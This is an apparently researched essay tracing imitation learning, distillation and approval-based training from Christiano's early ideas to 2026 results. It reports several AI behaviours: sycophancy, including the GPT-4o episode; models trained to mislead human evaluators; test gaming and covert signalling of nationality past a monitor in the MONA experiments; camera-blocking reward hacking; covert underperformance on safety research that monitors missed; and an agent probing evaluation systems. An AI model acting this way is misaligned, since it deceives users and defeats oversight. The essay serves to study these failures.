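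A later model with 3 billion parameters, VibeThinker-3B, scores 94.3 percent on the 2026 AIME, a US high-school math competition, according to Raschka's *VibeThinker-3B and the Strength of Post-Training*. The 3-billion-parameter learners of 2025 never scored above 10 percent on the 2024 competition. VibeThinker's developers trained it with reinforcement learning as well as examples, but didn't train it to use tools or to work as a programming agent.

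### Rewriting the lesson in the learner's own words

One way to fit a demonstration to a learner is to have the learner rewrite it. In *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Yang, Pang and colleagues (2024) showed a Llama 2 chat model each question with its reference answer and asked it to write its own response. They then trained the model on these responses. For math problems, they kept a rewritten answer only if it reached the right result, and otherwise used the original.

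The main benefit was that the model forgot less. Learning to call software functions from the original answers cut its arithmetic score from 29.4 to 21.5, while learning from rewritten answers left it at 29.1. The rewritten answers also led to a slightly higher score on function calling, 36.6 against 34.8.

Rewriting also preserved some of the model's safety training. Before the arithmetic training, the model responded safely to 99.8 percent of harmful requests. This fell to 82.1 percent after training on the original answers and 87.1 percent after training on the rewritten ones. When the requests included text designed to defeat the safety training, the rate fell from 88.9 percent to 54.8 percent with the original answers and 65.6 percent with the rewritten ones. The arithmetic problems contained nothing harmful, so the damage presumably came from pulling the model away from its usual way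 of answering. *MixSD* (2026) proposes a similar explanation, that words to which a model assigns low probability require larger changes to learn and so disrupt more of its earlier behavior.

Mendes, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation*, come closer to Christiano's setting because their demonstrators are people. They took human-written solutions to 417 competition problems that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had failed to solve in 32 attempts each. Training the model directly on these solutions made it worse. People write solutions for other people, so they skip steps that a reader can fill in but the model needs to write out.

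The remedy was to give a copy of the model the human solutions and have it write detailed versions in its own style. After training on these versions, the model solved up to 31 percent more problems within 128 attempts. Giving the copy only the final answers didn't work, so the humans' methods mattered as well as their answers.

When a model rewrites a derivation with the final result already available, it may force the steps to reach that result, for example by dropping an inconvenient term. Mendes and colleagues therefore also trained the model away from the habits of another copy, which was given only the key intermediate results and tended to skip the steps between them.

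### Grading the learner's own attempts

Even a well-matched example has a weakness. The learner studies text that someone else wrote, and once it makes a mistake of its own, it is in a situation the examples never covered. In on-policy distillation, the learner writes and the teacher grades. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, which the AI company published in October 2025, sets out the procedure:

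1. The learner, π, writes an answer to a prompt.
2. The teacher, τ, reads it and calculates how likely it would have been to write each token, given everything before it.
3. Each token earns a reward of ln τ(token) − ln π(token).
4. Reinforcement learning makes tokens with higher rewards more likely.

If the learner gives a word a probability of 50 percent and the teacher gives it 1 percent, the reward is ln(0.01/0.5), or about −3.9. Averaged over the learner's own choices, the reward is the negative of KL(π‖τ), so it is highest when the two models agree. Ziegler and colleagues used the same penalty, but with GPT-2 in place of the teacher and together with a reward model. Thinking Machines Lab notes that developers whose code already includes the penalty can switch to this method by changing one line.

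In one of its examples, a small model answered a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic, without accounting for the ice melting. The teacher penalized the words that began each mistaken line of reasoning, but not the wrong final answer, which was predictable from the preceding text.

Training also considers only the next token, because looking further ahead brought no improvement. The learner therefore gets guidance at each step and has no incentive to steer the text to where high scores from the teacher are easier to get. In this respect it resembles Christiano's act-based agents, although the guidance comes from a model's probabilities rather than a person's judgement.

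The developers of Qwen3, a family of open models, compared the method with ordinary reinforcement learning from the same starting point:

| Training | Score on 2024 AIME | Computing time (GPU hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Copying a teacher's answers | 55.0% | not reported |
| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 17,920 |
| Or then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 1,800 |

Thinking Machines Lab also used the method to restore an ability that a model had partly lost in training. Training on company documents and general chat raised the model's score on questions about the company from 18 to 36 percent, but lowered its score for following instructions from 85 to 79. The lab then used the original model as the teacher, after which the model scored 83 for following instructions and 41 on the company questions. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) reports that NVIDIA trained its flagship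 model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, this way with more than ten specialized teachers.

A better teacher doesn't always give better results. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained a learner with 1.5 billion parameters from two different teachers in separate runs. With a teacher of the same size that had gained new skills through reinforcement learning, the learner closed more than 80 percent of the gap between itself and the teacher. With a slightly stronger teacher of 7 billion parameters, the learner didn't improve, apparently because that teacher had learned from the same data and had nothing new to teach.

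In another test, two teachers were about equally good at math, but the learner gained more from the one whose likely next words overlapped more with its own. First training the learner on the other teacher's answers made that teacher's grading more useful. This training made the learner more like the teacher before grading began, whereas in Christiano's game the demonstrator also adapts to the learner.

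### A better-informed copy as the teacher

Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, combined the learner's own attempts with a teacher that always closely matches it. The teacher is the same model, prompted with the question, an expert's answer and an instruction to respond in its own way, while the learner sees only the question. The rest of the procedure is on-policy distillation with small changes to the scoring.

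On a task that required choosing the right software tool, a Qwen model succeeded 42 percent of the time alone and every time when it could see an expert's answer. With the answer in view, its behavior diverged from its normal behavior by 0.68 nats (KL divergence), compared with 1.26 for a model trained to copy the expert answers. A model that can see the answer can therefore demonstrate the skill with less change to the rest of its behavior.

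Self-distillation showed its clearest gain with a model that reasons at length before answering. The team trained it on medical questions whose expert answers didn't include such reasoning. Copying those answers shortened the model's reasoning and cut its accuracy from 31.2 to 23.5 percent, while self-distillation raised its accuracy to 43.7 percent. On science questions, self-distillation beat copying by four points in a model with 7 billion parameters and by seven points in one with 14 billion. It did worse than copying in a model with 3 billion, because a model that small makes poor use of an example. Self-distillation also took about four times as long to train as copying.

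Later results are less favorable. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, An and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on four models and four tasks, and on average each model learned less from it than from plain copying. Self-distillation lowered the score of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters from 48.0 to 41.4 percent, while copying raised it to 70.5. After training on one of the tasks, three of the four models had forgotten less with self-distillation than with copying. The Llama model kept its old abilities almost perfectly, but it became worse at the task it was supposed to learn.

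Zhu and colleagues think that a learner's early attempts in an unfamiliar subject are often wrong, and that the teacher grades wrong attempts unreliably. Their method keeps the better-informed copy as the teacher but replaces the learner's attempts with the expert's answer. At each word of that answer, the learner trains to match the probabilities the copy gives to every possible next word. The method beat plain copying by 0.6 to 1.8 points on average, but protected old abilities only slightly better. Shenfeld and colleagues had found that the learner's own attempts were essential on their tool task, so the two teams disagree about which part of the method matters.

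### How much of this is meeting halfway

Like the game in *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, most of these methods adapt the demonstration to the learner. One of Mendes and colleagues' techniques resembles Christiano's "intersection" of abilities. The learner proposes each word of a solution, and a copy of the learner that has seen the human's solution accepts the word if the copy gives it a high enough probability. Both would therefore plausibly write every accepted word. But the copy replaces each word it rejects with its own, so the finished solution can go beyond what the learner would have managed alone.

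Grading the learner's attempts doesn't solve the block-stacking problem unless the demonstrator also changes its behavior. Suppose the demonstrator stacks quickly 94 percent of the time, knocks the pile over 5 percent of the time and stacks slowly 1 percent of the time. The robot can't stack quickly, so it minimizes KL(robot‖demonstrator) by splitting its tries between the other two outcomes in the same 5-to-1 ratio, and it fails 83 percent of the time. If the demonstrator instead stacks slowly 95 percent of the time, minimizing the same divergence makes the robot succeed 95 percent of the time.

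Chi and colleagues' discriminator has the same limit. In a small simulation, the teacher's outputs formed several clusters, and the learner could produce only one cluster. Copying spread the learner's outputs over all the teacher's clusters, while training against the discriminator concentrated them on one the learner could reach. This is an improvement only if the outputs in that cluster are good, and in the robot example they would be piles of fallen blocks.

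Self-distillation does better here because it changes the demonstration. A robot that watches a demonstrator stack a tower quickly, then stacks it in its own way, would go slowly, as Hugh does in Christiano's game. It would first have to understand that the tower matters and the speed doesn't. In the game, Hugh makes that judgement. Self-distillation leaves it to the model, with limited checks on the result: Yang and colleagues compared final answers in math, and Shenfeld and colleagues read 50 of the teacher's responses. A model with a bad habit can reproduce it in the demonstrations it learns from.

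Most of these teams also had different aims, which were higher scores, lower costs or less forgetting, and they measured safety only occasionally. Few of them used a discriminator, because a teacher's probabilities give feedback on every word without one. When a company doesn't release those probabilities, developers need a substitute. A discriminator is one option, and *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* lists written scores and grading rubrics as others.

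Christiano partly expected this. In a companion post on Arbital, he predicted that imitation learning would involve some meeting halfway even if nobody planned it, because researchers would choose tasks their systems could do by methods those systems could copy. He still thought the process was worth making explicit, so that people could work out in advance how well it would work as human involvement became more expensive.

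### Writing, long tasks and physical skills

The gap between demonstrator and learner has turned out narrower for text than the 2015 posts suggest. A robot arm may be unable to move at human speed, but a language model can output any sentence a person can type. Because it was trained on a huge range of human writing, it also gives most ordinary sentences a reasonable probability from the start. But a weaker model lacks the knowledge to pick the right sentence, and Gudibande and colleagues found that starting from a larger model helped with this far more than adding examples to copy.

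Long tasks are harder because mistakes accumulate. A learner that makes a mistake once in 1,000 tokens on average has a 61 percent chance of getting through 500 tokens without one, but less than a 0.01 percent chance of getting through 10,000. On-policy distillation is meant to teach the learner to recover from such mistakes, but the teacher's help becomes less reliable as the text gets longer. Li, Zuo and colleagues got their best results with answers of up to 3,000 or 7,000 tokens, and training became unstable at 10,000 and 15,000.

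They also had the teacher take over unfinished answers. After the learner's first 1,000 tokens, the teacher's accuracy was 37 percentage points higher than the learner's, but after 16,000 it was only 2 points higher. Some of that drop is expected, because a teacher that takes over late can change less of the answer. But the teacher is also continuing a line of reasoning that it would never have started, which suggests that the method may not extend easily to agents that work for hours.

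Physical skills may be even harder to pass on. Thinking Machines Lab compares distillation to explaining a scientific result, which is much easier than discovering it, and contrasts this with sports, where the knowledge is in the muscles and each player has to practice. All the experiments described here used text, so they do not test Christiano's 2015 example of a slow robot.

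## 2023–2026: What models learn when people approve or reject their actions

Christiano expected act-based agents to be safe because users wouldn't approve of anything terrible and would correct smaller mistakes. Chatbots are now a large test of this argument, because developers train them partly on people's ratings of individual replies.

### Agreement as a way to earn approval

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found it in all five assistants they tested, which came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user questioned a correct answer, the assistants often apologized and sometimes switched to a wrong answer. Claude 1.3 admitted to mistakes it hadn't made on 98 percent of questions. The assistants also gave more positive feedback on a poem or an argument if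 the user claimed to have written it.

To find out whether ratings encourage this, the team took 15,000 pairs of replies from Anthropic's training data, each marked with the reply a person had preferred. GPT-4 labeled the replies on 23 features, and the team trained a statistical model to predict the preferences from the labels. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but no single feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percent. People also tended to prefer truthful replies.

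Sharma and colleagues then used 266 misconceptions to test whether agreement would be favored over truth. The reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2 scored a persuasive reply that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95 percent of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the mistake above the agreeable reply, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the agreeable reply higher 45 percent of the time. The test was severe because each agreeable reply was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts. Crowd workers also usually chose the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The workers didn't hold these false beliefs themselves, so they had no personal reason to favor agreement.

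Ratings are only part of the cause. Claude 2 was already sycophantic before its reinforcement learning began, and some forms of sycophancy increased during that training. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 versions of open models from different stages of training. Models trained only to predict text rarely dropped an answer when the user objected, while every version with further training did so. That further training includes copying written answers as well as learning from preferences, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of ratings. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) points out that studies of sycophancy don't measure how people perceive the replies.

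Christiano and Yudkowsky had argued about machines that wrongly predict what people approve of. A sycophantic model may predict approval correctly, because people do sometimes prefer agreement to the truth. Learning more about its raters won't fix the model's sycophancy, and could make it worse. Wei Dai had a similar worry about users who prefer advisers who agree with them.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

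On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025), the chatbot began to praise almost any idea, including harmful ones. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that the chatbot validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

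The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believed that this and other changes, each of which had looked helpful alone, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It noted that user feedback can favor agreeable replies. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI didn't publish an experiment separating the effects of the changes.

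Before release, the update generally did well on automatic tests, though none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released it. The company later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI corrected the mistake quickly. By Sunday, April 27, it could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The model didn't hide the problem or resist the rollback. The episode fits Christiano's prediction that an approval-directed agent with careless raters would behave badly in a way that somebody notices.

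However, approval of single replies had helped to cause the problem, and the correction depended on people looking at the model's behavior as a whole. One compliment does little harm, and a user who gives it a thumbs-up may be sincere. Getting the same encouragement every day is harmful, but nobody can judge that from one reply. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the rollback, said that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The correction was fast partly because the flattery was obvious. The milder sycophancy that Sharma and colleagues measured had been present in several companies' products without prompting a similar withdrawal.

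### Raters who can't check the answer

Flattery is fairly easy to recognize once someone looks for it. A confident argument for a wrong answer can be much harder to catch. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training on human feedback makes such arguments more convincing. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually with a reward model, as in Ziegler and colleagues' work.)

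In one task, a model with 7 billion parameters chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, a model of the same size wrote a program to solve a problem. Wen and colleagues hired 35 people to judge the arguments and 10 students to judge the programs. The evaluators saw 250 questions for each task and didn't know whether an output came from before or after the training. They had three minutes to judge an argument and ten to judge a program, and they earned a bonus for judging correctly.

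The team tried two reward models for the questions, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on people's general preferences between chatbot responses. They had too few human ratings to train a reward model for programming, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem. This roughly imitated how the students checked code.

| Task and reward | Increase in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
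|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose in every case, but the share of correct outputs barely changed. With the first reward model, evaluators misjudged 58.5 percent of the answers after training, which is worse than guessing. The trained model invented more believable evidence, such as statistics, and contradicted itself less. Its programs were harder to read, so the students relied more on their own tests, which wrong programs often passed. In one example, the trained model's program passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8 percent of the full set.

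In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems in the code behind the question task. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, but the model being trained received fewer than 500. They estimated that 86 to 88 percent of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model didn't receive the passage, so it could score arguments only on how persuasive they sounded. When they reran the original setup, the model answered with the same letter about 98 percent of the time.

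They then repeated the training for the general reward model, using a newer language model that could read the full passage and reason before answering. They also gave the reward model the passage. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent. When they went back to the shortened passages but kept the other changes, the model learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. The missing text therefore explains most of the difference in accuracy, but the newer model or its reasoning may have prevented the decline.

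Wen and colleagues had argued that the missing information was realistic, since real raters often can't read everything either. Their own evaluators would have had to read well over 1,000 words a minute to finish an average passage in the time allowed. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study and retrained only one of the three models. They found that the code had truncated about a third of the problems in the programming task, but didn't test how much this mattered.

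The corrected result is encouraging for tasks where both the model and the rater have access to the answer, because giving a true answer was a good way to earn approval in that setting. The original result is better evidence about tasks where neither can find the truth, so the model can improve its rating only by becoming more persuasive. Christiano feared this from a system that learns to manipulate people before it can do the work.

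### Rewarding one step at a time

Sycophancy and false arguments can earn approval within a single reply. An agent that takes many steps can also use an early step to make a later one score better. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) proposed MONA ("Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval"), a training method meant to remove the incentive for this. They described Christiano's approval-directed agents as having a similar aim.

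Unlike ordinary reinforcement learning, MONA adjusts the action *a* in situation *s* to increase only

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

Here r_I is the immediate reward, and r_A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing the action's results. Training is myopic because rewards for later steps don't affect what the agent learns from the current one, but the agent can still learn a long plan if the overseer can see why each step is useful.

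In the team's programming experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a problem, then wrote code to pass them. An automatic grader checked that the tests were correct but not that they covered the whole problem. Suppose that thorough tests and trivial tests both get full marks, worth 0.1, and that the model's code passes 60 percent of the thorough tests and all the trivial ones. The total reward is then 0.7 with thorough tests and 1.1 with trivial ones, so ordinary reinforcement learning favors trivial tests. With MONA, writing the tests earns 0.1 either way, so the model has no incentive to make them trivial.

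Ordinary training led the model to write tests that were correct but too easy. It scored well in training, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. The MONA model scored lower in training but wrote better code. Both models got the same feedback and tried trivial tests during training, but only the ordinarily trained model learned to rely on them.

In the second experiment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten version. The team invented the data so that nationality predicted the right decision every time, while cash flow predicted it 70 percent of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality in the rewritten version.

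The ordinary model learned to covertly signal the applicant's nationality through its tone. Given a Welsh applicant who earned \$61,468 a year and spent \$61,113, it praised her "very low debt-to-income ratio". When the team changed only her nationality to English, it warned that she had very little disposable income. The monitor almost never flagged this. Changing the nationality in other applications greatly reduced the ordinary model's accuracy but did not affect that of the MONA model, which did about as well as possible without information about nationality.

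The third experiment used a small grid on which an agent earns a point for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ends the task after the first box, but an agent that blocks the camera can score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports rates from the original team's published data. An agent with ordinary training blocked the camera to score twice in 91.5 percent of attempts and did the task as intended in 7.7 percent. With MONA, the figures were 0 and 99.9 percent.

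These results support Christiano's argument that an agent guided by approval of each action has no reason to carry out a long scheme against its overseer. But none of the approval came from people. It came from language models in the first two experiments and from a formula based on the desired behavior in the third. The first two tasks also had only two steps each, and the team designed all three so that cheating would be rewarded.

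MONA also still gives the model an incentive to mislead the overseer about its current action. Farquhar and colleagues say it can't solve sycophancy. In the programming task, a model could still cheat in the second step by hard-coding the expected answers. Developers therefore have to make each step small enough to judge accurately. Rating one chatbot reply at a time is already nearly the same as MONA, so MONA would not have prevented the GPT-4o episode.

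### Keeping results out of the approval

The protection also depends on the overseer predicting an action's value instead of measuring it. In a variant of the loan experiment, the team based its approval of each rewritten application on the decision a fixed copy of the model made after reading it. The model being trained soon learned to signal nationality to the copy through the tone of its rewrites, even though it was still trained on one step at a time.

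OpenAI responded to the GPT-4o episode in part by giving more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Longer-term feedback could reveal the harm of constant flattery, which a rating of one reply misses. But training a model to increase users' later satisfaction also gives it an incentive to change what satisfies them. Using the same feedback only to decide whether to release a model would carry less of this risk, because the model wouldn't be trained on it directly.

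Relying on predicted approval can reduce performance. The team proved that MONA can find the best possible policy if the overseer's foresight is perfect. If the overseer instead judges each action by how well a particular expert would do after it, MONA earns at least as much reward on average as that expert, whereas imitation can at best match the expert. But the agent won't learn a good plan whose value the overseer can't see. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. It looked like a blunder to top players, who understood only later that it was brilliant, so an overseer would probably have marked it down.

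The team didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because developers could still detect and fix most cheating, and the harm from what they missed was limited. The team was preparing for systems whose strategies people can't understand.

Heath's 2026 follow-up tested approval from an imperfect learned model. Heath trained one classifier to predict whether an action would lead to the intended behavior and another to predict cheating, then used the difference between their predictions as the approval. In the best run, the agent never cheated but did the task as intended only 11.9 percent of the time. This is weak evidence of safety, because an agent that usually fails has few chances to cheat. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and ran most versions only once. Longer training might improve the agent's performance or bring back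 the cheating.

### When the system sees further than its users

Christiano thought users would need to be roughly as intelligent as their machines. Under MONA, overseers can be somewhat less capable, since they can recognize a useful step without being able to think of it or finish the plan alone. They can also delegate the prediction to a research team or a prediction market, much as Christiano's overseers were to rely on AI assistants. But these helpers may pass on a mistake. In the loan task, traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden nationality, correctly predict a high reward and raise the price without telling anyone why. The overseer would then approve of the cheating without knowing about it.

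Mathematics now offers a way around this limit. *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance* (Aaronson, May 2026) describes how an OpenAI model solved a problem that Paul Erdős posed in 1946, about how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős conjectured that the number of pairs grows hardly faster than *n*. The model found arrangements in which the number grows as *n* to the power 1 + ε, where ε is about 10⁻³⁸. Soon afterward the mathematician Will Sawin raised the exponent to about 1.014, so at that point an expert could still understand the model's method well enough to improve it.

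By October 2026, few people could have judged some new proofs step by step. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) discusses OpenAI's AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard many optimization problems are to solve even approximately. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof introduces a completely new construction. OpenAI also released a version for Lean, a program that checks whether each step of a proof follows from what came before.

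An overseer in MONA has to predict whether a step will turn out to be useful, but the proof checker Lean only has to confirm that it is valid. A step that looks pointless, as Move 37 did, passes if the logic is right. People still have to make sure that the formal statement of the theorem means what they intended, which is usually much easier than following the proof. For this kind of work, users no longer need to be the system's peers, as long as they understand the question and trust the checker.

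This doesn't make the system act-based, because people accept the result without approving of the steps. The checker also verifies only the proof, not what else the system did while looking for it.

Most work has no such checker. Software tests come closest, but they cover only the cases someone thought to include, which is how wrong programs got past Wen and colleagues' evaluators. No program can confirm that a research plan is promising, a policy is wise or medical advice is right for a particular patient. Poor work can be hard to detect even in AI research. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) reported that its GPT-6 Astra model had done worse work on some safety research without disclosing it, and that the company's monitors had mostly missed it.

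Christiano's requirement still applies to such work, though raters can be less capable than the system if they have the right evidence. In Chandna and colleagues' experiment, accuracy rose once the model and its judge could both read the passage. Providing the evidence is simple when it is a story of a few thousand words, but much harder when it consists of months of experiments or effects that will appear only after people have acted on the advice.

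## 2024–2026: Reasoning models, outcome rewards and the safety of human-like behaviour

If a program can check the answer to a math problem, developers can reward a model for getting it right without a human rater, regardless of how the model reached the answer. Since 2024, developers have used such outcome rewards to train reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer.

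This training puts pressure on two of the early hopes. Christiano wanted designs in which only the human's decisions aimed at results in the world. He also saw a safety guarantee in exact imitation, since a perfect copy of a human does nothing the human wouldn't do. How much of either hope survives depends on how far training has moved a model away from human text:

| Kind of system | What training rewards | What keeps it close to human text |
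|---|---|---|
| Pure imitator, such as GPT-2 | Predicting text that people wrote | The training goal itself |
| Lightly tuned model, such as Ziegler and colleagues' summarizer | High predicted ratings, or copying a few thousand more examples | A KL penalty or a short training run |
| Heavily outcome-trained model | Right answers, over millions of attempts | Very little |

### Training on right answers

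The Chinese company DeepSeek described outcome training in unusual detail in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its developers first built an experimental model, R1-Zero, from one that had only learned to predict text. They skipped the usual stage of copying worked examples, for nearly the opposite of Christiano's reasons. They thought copying human reasoning would limit the model to the level of the examples and keep it from finding better methods that people don't use.

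1. The model writes 16 answers to a question, each with its reasoning.
2. A program rewards each answer for being correct and for following a required format.
3. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation.
4. Training makes answers with a positive result more likely and answers with a negative result less likely.

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct, a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and the format makes no difference. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer gets a credit of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Every word in an answer gets the same credit, including those in a mistaken step that the model later corrected. Early steps also get credit for contributing to later success, the incentive that MONA removes.

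R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps with 512 answers in each, or about 5.3 million answers. A person who spent a minute on each would need ten years of nonstop work, so nobody could have approved the reasoning step by step. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common in its reasoning, though nobody had taught it to double-check its work.

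R1-Zero optimized for results only in a narrow sense. It wrote text and a program checked the text, so it could not increase its reward by changing the outside world, except perhaps by writing code that interfered with the tests. But its designers let it use any method that ended in the right answer, whereas in Christiano's game the human chooses how to do the task and the machine follows.

### Why some methods drop the KL penalty

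DeepSeek kept a KL penalty but gave it a weight of 0.001. Ziegler and colleagues had used 0.03 to 0.1 for their summaries, although the formulas differ enough to make the comparison rough. DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the latest version of the trained model every 400 steps, so the penalty limited how fast the model changed more than how far it moved overall. An answer that became twice as likely in each of the 26 periods of 400 steps would end up 67 million times as likely as at the start.

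The company explained that thousands of training steps can take a model far from where it began, and that moving the reference point balances exploration against stability.

*DAPO* (2025), a training method from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, removes the penalty. Its developers reasoned that training on human ratings is supposed to change a model only slightly, while a reasoning model may have to change a lot. They also replaced the reward model with a rule that gives 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, because models tend to exploit flaws in a reward model.

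That rule removes one of Ziegler and colleagues' main reasons for the penalty, which was to keep outputs in the range where the reward model is reliable. Taylor wanted a human base distribution to protect against harms that the score leaves out. The rule doesn't provide that protection, because even a perfect answer checker scores only the answer.

DAPO limits each round of training by clipping, which removes any benefit from raising a word's probability by more than 28 percent in that round. The usual limit is 20 percent, but DAPO increased it so that training could more easily make unlikely words more likely. Because the limit starts afresh in every round, a word with a probability of 1 percent could still become almost certain in about 19 rounds.

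With DAPO, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters scored 50 percent on the 2024 AIME. DeepSeek's method had reached 47 percent with the same starting model and twice as many training steps. DAPO's developers tested most of their changes one at a time, but they did not test removing the penalty separately, so the effect of removing it is unknown. *UloRL* (2025) and *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) also train without the penalty. One reason to omit it is that, in one coding task, a penalty strong enough to stop cheating also stopped most of the learning.

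### Reasoning that drifts away from human writing

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. The model had learned both languages from its original training text, and the reward didn't depend on which one it used.

For the released model, R1, DeepSeek corrected this in two ways. Before reinforcement learning, it trained the model on thousands of examples of readable reasoning. Human annotators rewrote some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a conversational style, another language model rewrote more by following their examples, and people checked the results. During reinforcement learning, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the share of words in the intended language.

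The company measured the effect of this reward on a model with 7 billion parameters. Without the reward, the model's reasoning mixed languages more and more as training went on. Adding the reward kept the language consistent, with almost no change in math scores and a slight drop in coding scores. This departure from human writing could therefore be corrected with little loss in performance. It was also fairly harmless, since bilingual people mix languages too.

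The correction is weak evidence that the model thinks as a person does. DeepSeek made the reasoning more human-like mainly because users preferred it, and Gudibande and colleagues had already found that models trained to imitate ChatGPT copy its manner more easily than its knowledge. R1 more often wrote "I" where R1-Zero had written "we" or avoided the first person. *DeepSeek-R1* warns that this style may lead users to trust the model more than they should, and attributes the vivid reasoning largely to the company's own engineering.

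DeepSeek also trained R1 on approval, using a reward model for helpfulness that had learned from the preferences of another DeepSeek model, not people. When this training went on too long, the reward kept rising while the model got worse at programming. DeepSeek therefore used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps. Christiano had hoped that approval would restrain a system that pursued results, but here the predicted approval was easier to exploit than the answer checker.

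Overseers also use a model's reasoning text to catch misbehavior. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening.

### Agents that pursue a result

R1-Zero optimized for results only in a limited sense, but that limit doesn't apply to agents that use a computer. An agent's actions can reach the tests, the files and sometimes the system that scores it, so it may be able to succeed by changing them. AISI describes a cybersecurity test that a configuration mistake had made impossible. The model kept trying and went further than most human test-takers would have, running code on an outside service in an attempt to reach the institute's evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage.

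Learning to cheat may also change how a model behaves elsewhere. The forum post *emergent misalignment as contextual role inference* describes a 2025 study in which Taylor and colleagues (a different Taylor from the inventor of quantilizers) trained models on examples of reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in a scoring rule, in harmless tasks such as writing poetry and simple programs. The models then misbehaved in unrelated areas; some wrote fantasies about setting up dictatorships, and some encouraged people to do harmful things.

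These models learned to cheat by copying examples, so the study doesn't measure how often outcome rewards teach cheating. But it suggests that a loophole in a trivial task can matter, because training on one kind of minor misconduct also made the models worse in unrelated ways. By contrast, Christiano's claim that errors would stay small assumed that a machine with one wrong belief about its user would still be right about most other things.

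### The case that an imitator won't destroy us

None of this counts against a system that only imitates. In their 2025 article in *AI Magazine*, Cohen and Hutter argued that even a very advanced imitator would probably not cause human extinction. Their argument is short:

1. No human has ever gained total control over humanity.
2. Very few humans who did so would then accept human extinction.
3. A system that took control and let everyone die would therefore be a terrible imitation of a human, and easy to tell from one.
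4. Training pushes an imitator to be hard to tell from a human, and a more advanced imitator will succeed better at this.

The last step is where imitation differs from reinforcement learning. An imitator that understands people better imitates them more accurately, whereas a reinforcement learner may fully understand what people want and still choose whatever earns the most reward.

An imitator used billions of times will make even rare mistakes, but taking over the world would require a long series of actions that no human would take. If an imitator made each such mistake independently with a chance of 1 in 1,000, it would make ten in a row about once in 10³⁰ attempts. A convincing objection therefore has to explain why the mistakes would be coordinated. In most of the six arguments that Cohen and Hutter reject, the proposed explanation is that something inside the imitator has a goal of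 its own.

### Planners that aren't quite human

Like the objection Taylor summarized in 2016, David Krueger's *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019) starts from the idea that a good predictor of people must learn something like their planning. Krueger worries that it probably won't learn the process exactly. For example, a person may plan only a limited time ahead, while the imitator learns to plan without that limit. The imitator might then seek power or resources that the person would never have sought.

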